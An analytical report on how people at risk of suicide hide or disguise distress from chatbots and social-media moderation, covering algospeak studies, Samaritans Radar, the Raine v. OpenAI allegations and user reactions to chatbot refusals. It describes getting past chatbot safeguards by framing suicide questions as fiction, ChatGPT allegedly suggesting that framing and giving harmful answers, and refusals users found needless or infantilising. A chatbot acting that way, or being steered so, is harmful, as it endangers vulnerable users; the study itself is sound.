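Sophie Rottenberg, whose death NPR investigated, had people to turn to. When her mental health worsened in the autumn of 2024, she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a therapist, and both parents put her in touch with doctors about her physical symptoms. She told her parents about her anxiety and poor sleep, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". In December she told them that she was suicidal but that they need not worry, as her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in a New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Her therapist never learned that she was suicidal.

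Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist and played them down to her parents. Over the same months, she disclosed them openly to ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist named Harry. After her death, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found months of conversation with the chatbot, nearly 1,800 pages in all. The same person can therefore conceal suicidal thoughts from some listeners and disclose them to others, depending on what each might do with the information.

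NPR's account does not establish why Rottenberg made the choice she did. She may have wanted to spare her parents, feared what her therapist would do, or found it easier to type. Speaking generally, psychologist Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that people feel unable to turn to each other because they think they are a burden. That matches the most common answer in the survey of AI users, but there is no way to know whether it applied to Rottenberg.

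Reiley believes the chatbot helped to hide how bad things were. She thinks that without it, more of her daughter's distress would have reached her friend, therapist or parents, and her daughter might still be alive. That is plausible. Varadarajan and colleagues raise a related concern, that people who repeatedly take their troubles to AI have fewer chances to learn that other people would respond with care. But people also hide suicidal thoughts without any chatbot. *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), an essay prompted by the case, describes a suicide note its author, who survived, wrote to her parents decades earlier, at 25. She told them she had deliberately hidden her thoughts from them so that nobody would believe they should have been able to stop her.

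The case came to light because Rottenberg was open with ChatGPT and the record survived. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from both their family and the chatbot leaves no such record, so cases like hers probably make chatbot users look more candid than they are. She also died before OpenAI introduced alerts to parents or trusted contacts, so she had little reason to expect ChatGPT to tell anyone. It is impossible to know whether she would have been as open with a version that might.

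## Coded words: what social media moderation shows

Social media companies restricted posts about self-harm and eating disorders long before most people had used a chatbot, and users changed their words in response. Researchers could follow the change because many of the posts were public, whereas they seldom get to read chatbot conversations. Social media is therefore a useful guide to how people might disguise distress from a chatbot, although the two differ in important ways.

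### New spellings on Instagram

In February 2012 a widely read Huffington Post article described Tumblr blogs that celebrated extreme thinness. Other publications criticised Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr for doing too little about such content, and by May all three had announced plans to limit it. Instagram blocked searches for some of the hashtags people used to find these posts, and for others it showed a warning that users could click past.

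Chancellor and colleagues' *Thyghgapp* (2016) was the first large study of how users responded to hashtag restrictions. It used 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 by Instagram communities that promote eating disorders. Users had respelled the 17 restricted hashtags it examined by adding, dropping or swapping letters. The title is a respelling of "thigh gap". Each restricted hashtag had about 40 variants on average, and the variants became more complex over time.

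A respelling works only if the filter misses it and other users still recognise it. Posts often have several hashtags, so someone who searches for a familiar one can see a new spelling in the same post. If the platform restricts the new spelling, users can move on to another.

The communities that used the variants showed 15 to 30% more participation and support than those that used the original hashtags. According to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, posts under the variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider eating disorder community.

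The study can't establish that banning words makes things worse, which is the claim in that announcement's full headline. People who learn a new spelling are probably more committed to the community than those who don't. The restrictions may have driven casual users away and left a smaller, more troubled group, without making anyone worse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a comparison group whose hashtags Instagram had not restricted.

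Under either explanation, a filter that recognised only the original hashtags would have missed the posts that most often mentioned suicide and self-harm. Those posts do not measure who was at risk, but they are a good reason not to assume that a word filter misses people at random.

Another study by Chancellor's group looked at posts that disappeared from Instagram. According to *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, a review of research on teenagers, the study linked pro-eating-disorder posts that were later removed with a higher risk of self-harm and suicide. Hashtags could often be used to predict which posts would be removed. Deleting such a post protects other users from it, but may also remove a sign that the person who wrote it needs help.

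The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the hashtags searchable and adding links to organisations that offer help on the results page. It also proposed that Instagram's search box suggest recovery-related terms instead of similar hashtags. People would then have less reason to invent new spellings, because the old ones would still work. The team had not tested these ideas.

### Hashtags that outsiders cannot read

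Self-harm communities on Instagram also used hashtags that outsiders would not understand. For *Secret Society 123* (2016), Megan Moreno and colleagues collected 201 public posts that used a misspelled self-harm hashtag and examined the other hashtags on those posts. They found ten ambiguous terms connected with self-harm. Some were misspellings, and others were everyday words that had acquired a second meaning.

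Only about a third of the relevant hashtags triggered Instagram's warning. Search results for one hashtag the researchers followed, a name for the wider self-harm and mental illness community, grew from around 900,000 at the first count to more than 1.5 million at the second.

A moderator can add a coded misspelling to a blocklist without affecting many other people. An everyday word used as code is much harder to restrict, because most people use it in its ordinary sense. Any detector that checks words one at a time has the same problem.

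The search results also don't show how many people are in distress. One person may post hundreds of times, and people add popular hashtags to unrelated posts to gain an audience. Moreno and colleagues showed that the warnings were unreliable, but did not ask users why they chose a particular hashtag. Some may have wanted to avoid the warning, and others may only have wanted people like themselves to find them.

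### Algospeak and guesswork on TikTok

Algospeak is the use of substitute words and spellings to avoid automated moderation, and TikTok made it familiar to the general public. The best-known example is "unalive", which replaces words like "kill" and "suicide". Creators also use algospeak to discuss sex, sexuality, drugs and politics, and many of them are not in distress.

Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, published in 2023. The creators tried to predict how the platform's algorithm would treat a video, then changed words they thought would get it removed or restricted. They kept the altered words clear enough for the intended audience to find and understand. Many considered the moderation unfair, complaining that it ignored context, made mistakes, seemed random and fell harder on marginalised groups.

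TikTok did not tell creators exactly which words its systems reacted to, so they had to guess. If a video reached few people, its creator might blame a word when viewers had found the video dull. The creator might then avoid that word for good, and others might do the same. The linguists Kendra Calhoun and Alexia Fawcett, who also published interviews with TikTok users in 2023, found that people could be wrong about what the platform moderated.

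People can therefore change their language to suit a rule that does not exist. A company that relaxes its moderation may see no change in what people write, because they are reacting to the rule they believe exists. Even announcing the change may not help if users don't trust the company.

Coded words also reach people who don't want to see them. *Exploring Adults' Engagement with Suicide, Self-Harm, and Eating Disorder Content Online* (Preston-Jones and Bailey Wilson, 2026) reports interviews with 30 adults, commissioned by the UK regulator Ofcom. Twenty-one had first-hand experience of suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. Some liked being able to mute keywords because it gave them control over what they saw. Others expected muting to be hard work because they would have to keep adding new terms, spellings and codes. An altered spelling that gets past TikTok's filter can also get past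 the muted keywords of someone in recovery.

In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, a study by Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, one interviewee similarly said that when people use a phrase that sounds like "suicide", the platform does not review the post, yet anyone can still read it. The interviewee thought extreme limits could do as much damage as having none, because people found ways around them instead of sharing in a more informed way.

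### Why people used codes

The adults interviewed for Ofcom said some people used coded language to talk about self-harm without moderators or outsiders noticing, while others used it to find harmful material. One person, whom the researchers call Morgan, learned a community's terms and used them to find accounts that Morgan knew would be triggering. Morgan found this addictive, and the material made Morgan's self-harm worse.

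These uses resemble the two aims of masking distress from a chatbot, but on social media the same word can serve both. If a platform allows a coded word so that people can support each other, people can also use it to find dangerous content. A chatbot can avoid this by continuing to talk while withholding dangerous information.

Having to use a code can also hurt. One adult interviewed for Ofcom said that avoiding filtered words added "another layer of taboo" and left people feeling more isolated and ashamed when they were trying to communicate but could not say what was happening to them. This was one person's view, and the study excluded people who were currently suicidal or self-harming. Still, it suggests that masking can do harm even when everyone understands the code. If a student tells a chatbot that she wants to "unalive" herself and it responds kindly, she may still feel that the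 real word was unacceptable.

### What removal felt like

In 2019 Meta and other companies introduced new restrictions on self-harm and suicide content, including warnings, blurred images and referrals to sources of help. Marchant and colleagues surveyed people about these measures in spring 2022 and published the results in August 2026. They analysed 5,294 responses, mostly from young women and nonbinary people. The respondents' average age was just under 19, and 95% had a history of self-harm. They were recruited through social media and a register of volunteers for self-harm research, so the results do not describe social media users in general.

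Respondents split almost evenly on whether the restrictions made social media safer. About a third said the changes had affected what they saw, but only about a tenth said they had affected what they posted. Most reported no change at all, which counts against the idea that moderation drives everyone into code. The tenth who said their posting was affected may have posted less, softened their words or switched to coded ones, but the survey did not distinguish between these. It also included many people who may rarely have posted about self-harm.

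Platforms had removed or censored posts by a minority of respondents. How those people felt about it depended heavily on what the post contained.

| Why the platform acted | Share who had experienced it | Found it harmful | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| Visible healed scars | 21% | 90% | 1% |
| Recovery, awareness or positive mental health | 21% | 87% | 3% |

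The last two columns cover only people who had experienced that kind of removal and answered the question. The rest of this group found the removal neither harmful nor helpful.

Even when the post contained self-harm content, more than half found its removal harmful. But almost everyone objected when the platform acted against healed scars, which they could not remove, or against a post about getting better. The platform had treated these people as a danger when they were trying to live normally or encourage others. A crisis detector can make a similar mistake if it treats someone's account of an attempt ten years ago as a current emergency. Such a false alarm may teach people to avoid the subject, even if they are later in real danger. Marchant and colleagues did not follow people over time, so they could not test whether this happens.

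About 85% of respondents wanted to be able to keep such a post for themselves while the platform hid it from everyone else. In focus groups held before the survey, people who used their accounts as journals described their sadness when posts disappeared. Part of what they lost was a private record of what they had been through. A user who has confided in a chatbot for months may similarly fear losing the conversation more than seeing a hotline number.

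Platforms also suspended the accounts of 11% of respondents over self-harm rules. Only about a third of these people received a clear explanation, and three-quarters found the suspension harmful. Without an explanation, users have to guess which words or images caused the suspension, as the creators on TikTok did.

Platforms still have reason to restrict some content. Around three-quarters of respondents with a history of self-harm said content they had seen online had led them to harm themselves more severely. Some interviewees in the same study remembered how easily they had found graphic posts when they were younger, and they welcomed the restrictions. Most of the adults interviewed for Ofcom wanted platforms to act faster, with better human judgement and more room for recovery and peer support.

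### What people wanted from referrals

Social media platforms were showing helpline messages long before chatbots did, so people at risk have had time to form opinions about them. In a survey by Marchant and colleagues, more than three-quarters of respondents had seen one, and about a third had contacted one of the services. But roughly half felt the suggested sources of help were not relevant to them, and fewer than one in five said they would be likely to try the accompanying self-help tips.

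The interviewees' comments partly explain this. One person in the UK said the helpline numbers they saw on TikTok were usually American. Another thought a suggestion to take a screen break might help someone with moderate depression, but doubted that advice to find enjoyable activities would help someone planning suicide. Adults interviewed for Preston-Jones and Bailey Wilson's study also thought referrals were well meant but often inadequate, particularly during acute distress. One complained that they were general and mostly pointed to other places that didn't really help either.

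The survey respondents were much more positive about referrals that suited them. About 80% said they would be more likely to seek or accept help if they could text or message someone instead of calling a helpline. Fifty-seven percent said the same about help specific to their area, and 46% would prefer the option of having someone contact them.

Choice may explain why that last figure differs from the finding of the phone survey study by Knorr and Ammerman, in which most participants who had thought about hiding their suicidal thoughts did not want the researchers to contact them. Those participants could not choose whether a high score led to a call, while Marchant and colleagues asked people about contact as an option. Many people may welcome contact if they can control it, but hide their distress if they can't.

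Some platforms message a user after someone else reports their post out of concern, and people also had mixed reactions to these messages. Two-thirds of respondents thought such a message was helpful, and 28% said it would make them more likely to seek help, but half felt it could make someone feel isolated or lonely. Several interviewees would rather hear from a friend directly. One, who had not always known what to say to friends in trouble, suggested that platforms could also advise the worried friend.

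### Samaritans Radar

The closest precedent for a crisis alert is Samaritans Radar, a short-lived Twitter tool that the charity Samaritans launched in late October 2014. Anyone could sign up, and the tool scanned the tweets of every account they followed for phrases that might suggest distress. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to offer support.

The tool scanned the tweets of people who had not signed up, and it did not notify them. Samaritans pointed out that the tweets were public, so subscribers could have read them anyway. Many Twitter users with mental health problems were still angry that the system collected and judged their words without consent. They also feared that it would alert a stalker or bully when they were most vulnerable, since anyone who followed an account could subscribe. Some warned that people would stop talking about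 their mental health on Twitter.

Samaritans let people opt out, but they first had to learn about the tool and then contact the charity. Petitioners asked Twitter to shut the tool down, and privacy specialists questioned whether it was lawful. Samaritans suspended it on 7 November, after little more than a week, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

The dispute shows that people may accept an audience and still object to being monitored. Someone who tweets about a bad night expects friends to see it and perhaps reply. It feels different when software picks out the tweet and sends it to someone as a warning, even if that person could have found it alone. Chatbot users may make the same distinction. They know that a company's computers process what they write, but many would feel differently about software that assesses their risk and reports the result.

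It is less clear whether Radar made people hide anything. The protest is good evidence that people disliked the tool, but the tool lasted only a few days, and no one measured whether users changed what they wrote. Those who complained publicly may also have felt more strongly than those who said nothing. Some people may have been glad to think that a friend would notice.

Today's alerts also address some of the objections. Adults who use ChatGPT choose their own trusted contact, so a stalker cannot sign up to watch them. Alerts to parents are closer to Radar, because the teenager does not choose the recipient in the same way, and some teenagers fear a parent more than anyone else.

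### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

The most important difference between TikTok and a chatbot is the audience. On TikTok, a code succeeds when viewers understand it but the moderation system doesn't recognize it. A chatbot user is writing only to the model, which has to interpret the message correctly to give a useful reply. Language models generally recognize common substitutes, such as "unalive" for suicide, and can respond just as they would to the ordinary word.

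Substituted words could still get past a separate classifier that is less capable than the model, or a simple keyword list like the one Character.AI appears to have used in 2024. The user might then get a sympathetic answer without a banner. A code can also make real distress sound like a joke, so that the model recognizes the word but underestimates the seriousness of the distress. Neither possibility gives people much reason to develop increasingly elaborate spellings, as the Instagram communities did. A spelling that is too obscure for the detector may also be too obscure for the chatbot.

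Someone who wants a chatbot to understand them without intervening has more reason to present their distress as hypothetical or understate it than to change how they spell a word. Searching chat logs for coded words would therefore probably miss most masking.

Codes should also spread more slowly among chatbot users. Anyone on Instagram could see which hashtags others were using, but chatbot conversations are private, so users cannot copy each other's wording or build a shared vocabulary there. They can still exchange advice on Reddit or TikTok and use words they learned there with a chatbot.

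Chatbot users, however, can get much faster feedback than video creators, who may never know why a video reached few people. Someone who sees a helpline banner straight after a message can rephrase the message and check whether the banner returns. But Claude's banner does not reappear for about two hours after the user dismisses it, so a person who rewords a message ten minutes later might wrongly conclude that the new wording prevented the banner. Alerts to parents are even harder to learn from, because a teenager may not know whether a parent has received one.

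Platform moderation and chatbot crisis interventions also have different purposes. A platform removes a graphic post largely to protect other people from it, and its author may lose an audience, a journal or an account. A private conversation has no other readers, and the crisis intervention is meant to help the person who wrote the message, who usually fears a referral, a colder tone or an alert. People's anger when Instagram removed pictures of their scars therefore cannot be used to predict how they would feel about a hotline banner, which removes nothing. It may be a better guide to how they would feel if a chatbot ended the conversation.

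For the same reasons, the numbers from social media do not apply to chatbots. The 15 to 30% difference in engagement on Instagram depended on an audience that could like and comment. The tenth of survey respondents who changed what they posted were reacting to rules about public content. Knorr and Ammerman's participants were more like chatbot users because they answered privately, but their study had its own safety procedure, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for chatbots.

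Like social media users, people talking to chatbots try to predict how a system they cannot see into will react, adjust their words, and sometimes guess wrong.

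## Distress presented as fiction, a hypothetical or someone else's problem

Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide may be writing a novel, revising for a psychology exam or worrying about a friend. Developers want chatbots to help all of these people. A good answer therefore depends on the purpose the user gives, and a person at risk can give a false one.

### Why the purpose matters

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a crisis line counsellor says to a caller. They could be a novelist who needs dialogue, a student who needs the principles counsellors follow, or a worried friend who needs to know what will happen if they persuade someone to call. The chatbot can't check which of them is asking, but in this case it doesn't need to, because a person asking for themselves could safely read any of the three answers.

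Some ways of disguising distress lead to more helpful answers than others. People who describe their own distress as a friend's still get much of what they need, because good advice for a worried friend covers how to ask about suicide and where to find support. Good advice for a novelist is about character and pacing, so someone who expresses their own distress through a character may get compliments on how convincing the despair is instead of support.

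Some information is dangerous if the user's stated reason for requesting it is false. This risk is at issue in Raine v. OpenAI, the best-documented dispute over requests presented as fiction writing.

### What the Raines allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. Their *First Amended Complaint* contains allegations, and the family selected its excerpts from his chats.

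According to the Raines, ChatGPT at one point gave Adam crisis resources, then changed its response after he said that his question about suicide was for a fictional character.

The family alleges that the idea came from ChatGPT. It had earlier mentioned creative writing as one reason he might be asking, and also offered to talk if his reasons were personal. They argue that this taught him how to get around the safeguards. A more cautious reading is that ChatGPT was right to ask about his reasons but, by suggesting one, showed him which answer would be acceptable. An open question about how he was doing would not have suggested an answer.

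eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* also reported that the chatbot had suggested the workaround. That is not a court finding, and the article may simply be repeating the family's account.

The complaint also describes what Adam told ChatGPT before and after this exchange.

| Date | What Adam told ChatGPT, according to the Raines |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | He thought about suicide when his anxiety was bad |
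| 10 March 2025 | He often imagined killing himself, and he asked whether ChatGPT considered him suicidal |
| Undated, apparently between 10 and 21 March | He intended to kill himself that night |
| About 21 March | A question was for a fictional character |
| 22 March | He had attempted suicide |
| 24 March to 4 April | He had made further attempts |
| 10 April | He had been suicidal since he was about 11 |

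If these dates are right, ChatGPT described his thoughts as suicidal ideation about 11 days before he mentioned a character. He told it about an attempt about a day later.

Adam's message appears to meet the definition of masking. He was at risk, he presented his question as fiction, and the timing suggests that he did so because ChatGPT had held back. That motive is an inference, since he may have been repeating a reason ChatGPT had offered him. Either way, he disguised one request while being open about his suicidal thoughts in general, so masking can be limited to a single message.

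Adam Raine may not have wanted to hide his distress from his family either. The Raines allege that he tried to get his mother to notice an injury, and that when he later told ChatGPT he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would stop him, it urged him not to.

The family also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. But the system allegedly gave the last image he uploaded, shortly before his death, a score of 0% for self-harm risk.

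The Raines claim that OpenAI could also have analysed whole conversations for patterns. They describe what this "would have revealed", which suggests that nobody had done it.

### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Its main defence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), was that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

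Silberling (2025), in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, reported that OpenAI also claimed Adam had got around its safeguards. In its filing, quoted in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, OpenAI argued that if anything about ChatGPT could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

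OpenAI cited its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's or guardian's consent and prohibit anyone from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its protective measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI promised to handle such cases with care and transparency in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published on the day of the filing. It also said, according to The Decoder, that the Raines had quoted only selected parts of the chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The seal protects Adam's privacy but prevents the public from checking either side's account.

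### Where the case stands

The Raines' suit is now part of a much larger dispute. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed a motion that discussed Raine and seven other cases and asked for related cases to be handled together. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reported that in February the San Francisco court ordered 12 cases to be coordinated. By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

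Coordination lets one judge handle questions the cases share. It doesn't mean the judge accepts the families' claims. No reported ruling has decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death, whether its design was defective or whether he broke the terms of use.

One shared question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules for defective products. The families argue that design decisions, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, were product defects.

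An earlier Florida case against Character.AI offers limited guidance. The court let claims about the chatbot's design proceed in May 2025, and the parties later settled. In National Law Review's interpretation, the ruling treated the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a defence-side analysis, describes whether a chatbot is a product as a still open question.

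If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, it may matter whether OpenAI could have foreseen the misuse it describes. People had used fictional scenarios to get around chatbot safeguards long before Adam's death. OpenAI would find it especially hard to call the tactic unforeseeable if ChatGPT suggested it.

### Did the disguise defeat the safeguards?

The family's own account partly supports OpenAI's argument. In it, ChatGPT first gave Adam crisis resources, then responded differently once he mentioned a character. Someone who saw only that exchange could not have known whether he was writing a story.

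Disguising a request cannot get around a safeguard that applies whatever the user's purpose. The Raines point out that ChatGPT refuses to provide the full text of a copyrighted book. If it had applied an equally firm rule to dangerous information about suicide, Adam would have gained nothing by mentioning a fictional character.

The Raines allege that OpenAI required outright refusals on self-harm from July 2022 until May 2024, when it told ChatGPT to stay in the conversation instead. OpenAI says instead that from early 2023 it trained ChatGPT to refuse to give self-harm instructions while responding supportively. A blanket refusal to discuss the subject would also have turned away people who only wanted to talk.

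The family partly blames OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. They claim it required ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and barred it from asking users to clarify their intent. The second claim seems to conflict with the exchange they quote, in which ChatGPT invited Adam to explain why he was asking.

The disguise also doesn't explain Adam's last exchange with ChatGPT. As the Raines quote it, he did not claim to be writing fiction, and ChatGPT referred to the date he had said he planned to die. They allege that ChatGPT still gave him a harmful answer, which would mean the safeguards failed when he was hiding very little.

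The length of his conversations may be part of the explanation. The Raines cite OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in which it scored 100% on single-message requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. These tests cannot establish what went wrong in Adam's case, but they are a reason to doubt that his story was the only cause.

### Had he already given himself away?

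The Raines argue that Adam's earlier statements should have made the fictional purpose unbelievable. If their dates are right, this is persuasive, because a friend who had heard him talk openly about suicide 11 days earlier would be alarmed by the question, whatever reason he gave.

A chatbot may not have the same information as that friend, because it responds to the current conversation and whatever its memory feature has carried over from earlier ones. The Raines say the memory feature was on and that ChatGPT had the full history of Adam's suicidal thoughts, but their excerpts don't show whether he made the earlier statements in the same conversation. If he did, ChatGPT had clear evidence against the story. If he made them elsewhere, the evidence it had depended on what the memory feature had saved. The sealed transcripts could help settle this.

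OpenAI's monitoring would matter in either case because, if the family's figures are right, it gave the company evidence that the same user was repeatedly discussing self-harm, even if the model answering him did not have access to all of that evidence.

OpenAI's own defence also weakens its claim that Adam circumvented ChatGPT's safeguards. The company says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, which it could hardly have done without repeatedly detecting signs of possible risk. Some of those referrals may have been standard responses to the subject, but they still make it hard to argue that he hid his distress. OpenAI's evidence of his earlier suicidal thoughts also comes from what he told the chatbot. He may have said some of it too late to affect the disputed exchange, since, according to the complaint, he made one such statement the day before he died.

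A chatbot shouldn't hold earlier disclosures against a user forever, but a disclosure from 11 days ago is a much easier case than one from ten years ago. When a disclosure is that recent, the chatbot should give it more weight than a stated purpose it cannot check.

The published excerpts therefore support the Raines' case on this point. The fictional purpose may explain one exchange, but not why the safeguards failed so often around it. That judgement could change if the full transcripts contain other stories, or clearer refusals that the family left out.

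The argument would be weaker if someone started a new conversation with a chatbot that had no memory of earlier ones, said nothing about themselves and mentioned a character in the first message. The developer would still be responsible for deciding what information users can get by presenting a request as fiction.

OpenAI's terms of use may matter in court, but they do little to protect anyone. A person in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to stop because a contract forbids using ChatGPT for suicide. Someone who knows the rule might conclude that talking about suicide is also forbidden, which would give them another reason to hide suicidal thoughts.

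### Other lawsuits

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a legal blog, lists four more deaths from the November 2025 motion. The people who died were 17, 23, 26 and 48, and all four suits accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide. That allegation does not depend on whether the users disguised their distress, and the list does not indicate whether any of them gave an innocent reason for their questions.

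A more recent lawsuit involves abstract conversations in which the user is not reported to have given a false reason for his questions. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, his father's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. In late March he began expressing suicidal thoughts and asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself. The suit claims that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

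A detector might mistake conversations like Mathias's with ChatGPT for a student's interest in philosophy. But he was not masking distress if he was sincerely interested in the ideas and then spoke openly about himself. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) quotes his father, who believes ChatGPT persuaded his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The court has not decided whether that is true.

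These lawsuits can't be used to estimate how often people at risk invent an innocent purpose. A case reaches court only if someone discovers the conversations, blames the company and finds a willing lawyer. The Raines say that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched Adam's devices. Lawyers also have reason to choose cases with damaging transcripts, and people have no reason to sue when a chatbot recognises the distress behind a story and helps.

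Some of the 33 coordinated suits concern people who did not die, and the total does not measure how many users disguised their distress. Dividing it by the number of ChatGPT users would not produce a meaningful rate.

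## What users report doing after a chatbot redirects them

Researchers have asked people what they did when a chatbot answered a painful message with a hotline number, advice to see a professional or a refusal, in less extreme cases than those in lawsuits. Some took the advice. Others argued, changed their wording, withheld things, tried another chatbot or gave up. Only changing wording and withholding things can be masking, and there is little evidence of either.

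### The study of refusals

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, examined what happens when a chatbot refuses someone who wants mental health support. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. Thirteen of the users had been refused themselves. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each.

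The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it did not engage with a request in the way the user could reasonably expect, even if it only changed the subject politely. Many of their examples therefore have nothing to do with suicide. One user wanted help with an online quarrel, and another was asking about prayer. These users' reactions are useful, but someone at risk of suicide may react differently.

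Survey participants also rated example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral score of 4. Individual ratings varied so much that the gap between the two groups means little. Across both groups, participants expected worse effects in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07). That fits the accounts of users who later came to accept a refusal, but the participants were judging other people's cases and could only guess at the long-term effects.

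### Five phases of a refusal

Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five phases. In the first, before any refusal, users build up expectations. One man in his late forties or early fifties, labelled U2 in the study, had read newspaper articles about people talking to AI characters and heard friends describe wonderful conversations. He came to think of ChatGPT as a friend and was angry when it would not discuss something, because a friend is "supposed to talk to me about everything".

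In the second phase, the trigger, many users felt that the chatbot had misread them. When U5, a man aged 66 or older, mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He had found it easier to be honest with a chatbot than with a person, but it no longer seemed to be on his side, and he wondered what would happen to the information. The misunderstanding about alcohol made him feel watched, although nobody had threatened to report him.

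The third phase is the wording of the refusal. Users distinguished "hard" refusals, in which the chatbot says flatly that it can't help, from "soft" ones, in which it steers the conversation elsewhere. U1, a disabled woman who used ChatGPT mainly for companionship, felt ashamed when she first received a hard refusal, but she came to prefer them because she could tell that something she had said was "tripping the system". She took longer to recognise soft refusals, which appeared in otherwise supportive paragraphs and made her trust the rest of the reply less.

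The clear refusals U1 preferred are more honest with the user, but they also give someone who wants to mask distress the best information about what to avoid. U1 did not say she used them that way.

In the fourth phase, the chatbot offers a referral. U1 distrusted the 988 line because she thought an unnecessary call could bring the police to someone's door. She also said that 988 had once checked her location, which felt to her like an invasion of privacy. Her fear has some basis, since Tang and colleagues note that US crisis lines may trace a caller or involve the police when they believe the danger is imminent. But Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which the line reduced immediate risk among suicidal callers, and people who are too afraid to call miss that benefit.

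Other objections were about tone. U5 felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor, which he already knew he could do. U1 found suggestions such as going for a walk insensitive to disabled people. U2 thought he was more receptive because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

The professionals generally supported referring users to people, because they considered a chatbot's replies too unpredictable for a crisis. But one said that getting only a hotline number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them", and another thought that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that not even the AI wanted to help.

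The study's fifth phase, the aftermath, includes its clearest statement of a reason to mask distress. One professional, listed as a peer support specialist, described clients who get upset when staff intervene because of their suicidal intent. These clients say something like "I'm not going to tell you anything" because they don't want another call to the police. This account is second-hand and concerns people in human care, not chatbot users. The professional hoped to rebuild trust with such clients and doubted that an AI could do the same. A chatbot user can also stop mentioning the subject without warning that they will say no more.

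### Six responses

Users' accounts of what they did next fall into six groups.

| Response | What the person does | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Takes the advice, or later judges it right | Several accounts, plus survey figures that do not isolate the effect of a referral |
| Decline openly | Says no and explains why | One detailed account |
| Reword | Changes the message to get a different reply | One published essay and a general finding without numbers |
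| Omit | Leaves out what might trigger a reaction | One clear account, from someone who may not have been at risk |
| Switch product | Takes the matter to another chatbot | One clear account, apparently about religious practice |
| Stop | Ends the conversation or gives up on the chatbot | Several accounts, with little about what happened later |

U2 is the best example of a user who came to accept being redirected. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT "did the right thing" by telling him to seek help, and he wished he had listened sooner instead of getting angry. U3, a younger man, also came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but he was left feeling that nobody could help him.

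Ajmani and colleagues' survey of 53 users had more hopeful results. They also interviewed 16 experts. This study is separate from the one by Tang and colleagues, which also had 53 survey responses and 16 interviews. After turning to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, 60% of the users surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues did something that evidence supports. Twenty-two percent used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Some might have done so anyway, and the survey had no comparison group.

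None of the 53 participants in the study by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. In the social media survey by Marchant and colleagues, about a third of respondents had contacted a service that a platform suggested. The design of the first study may partly explain the difference, since it asked about one memorable occasion and only four people described turning to the chatbot with active suicidal ideation. Many of the others may not have needed a suicide line. People don't necessarily object to seeing the number, since participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues most favoured a reply that acknowledged the person's words and then gave crisis resources.

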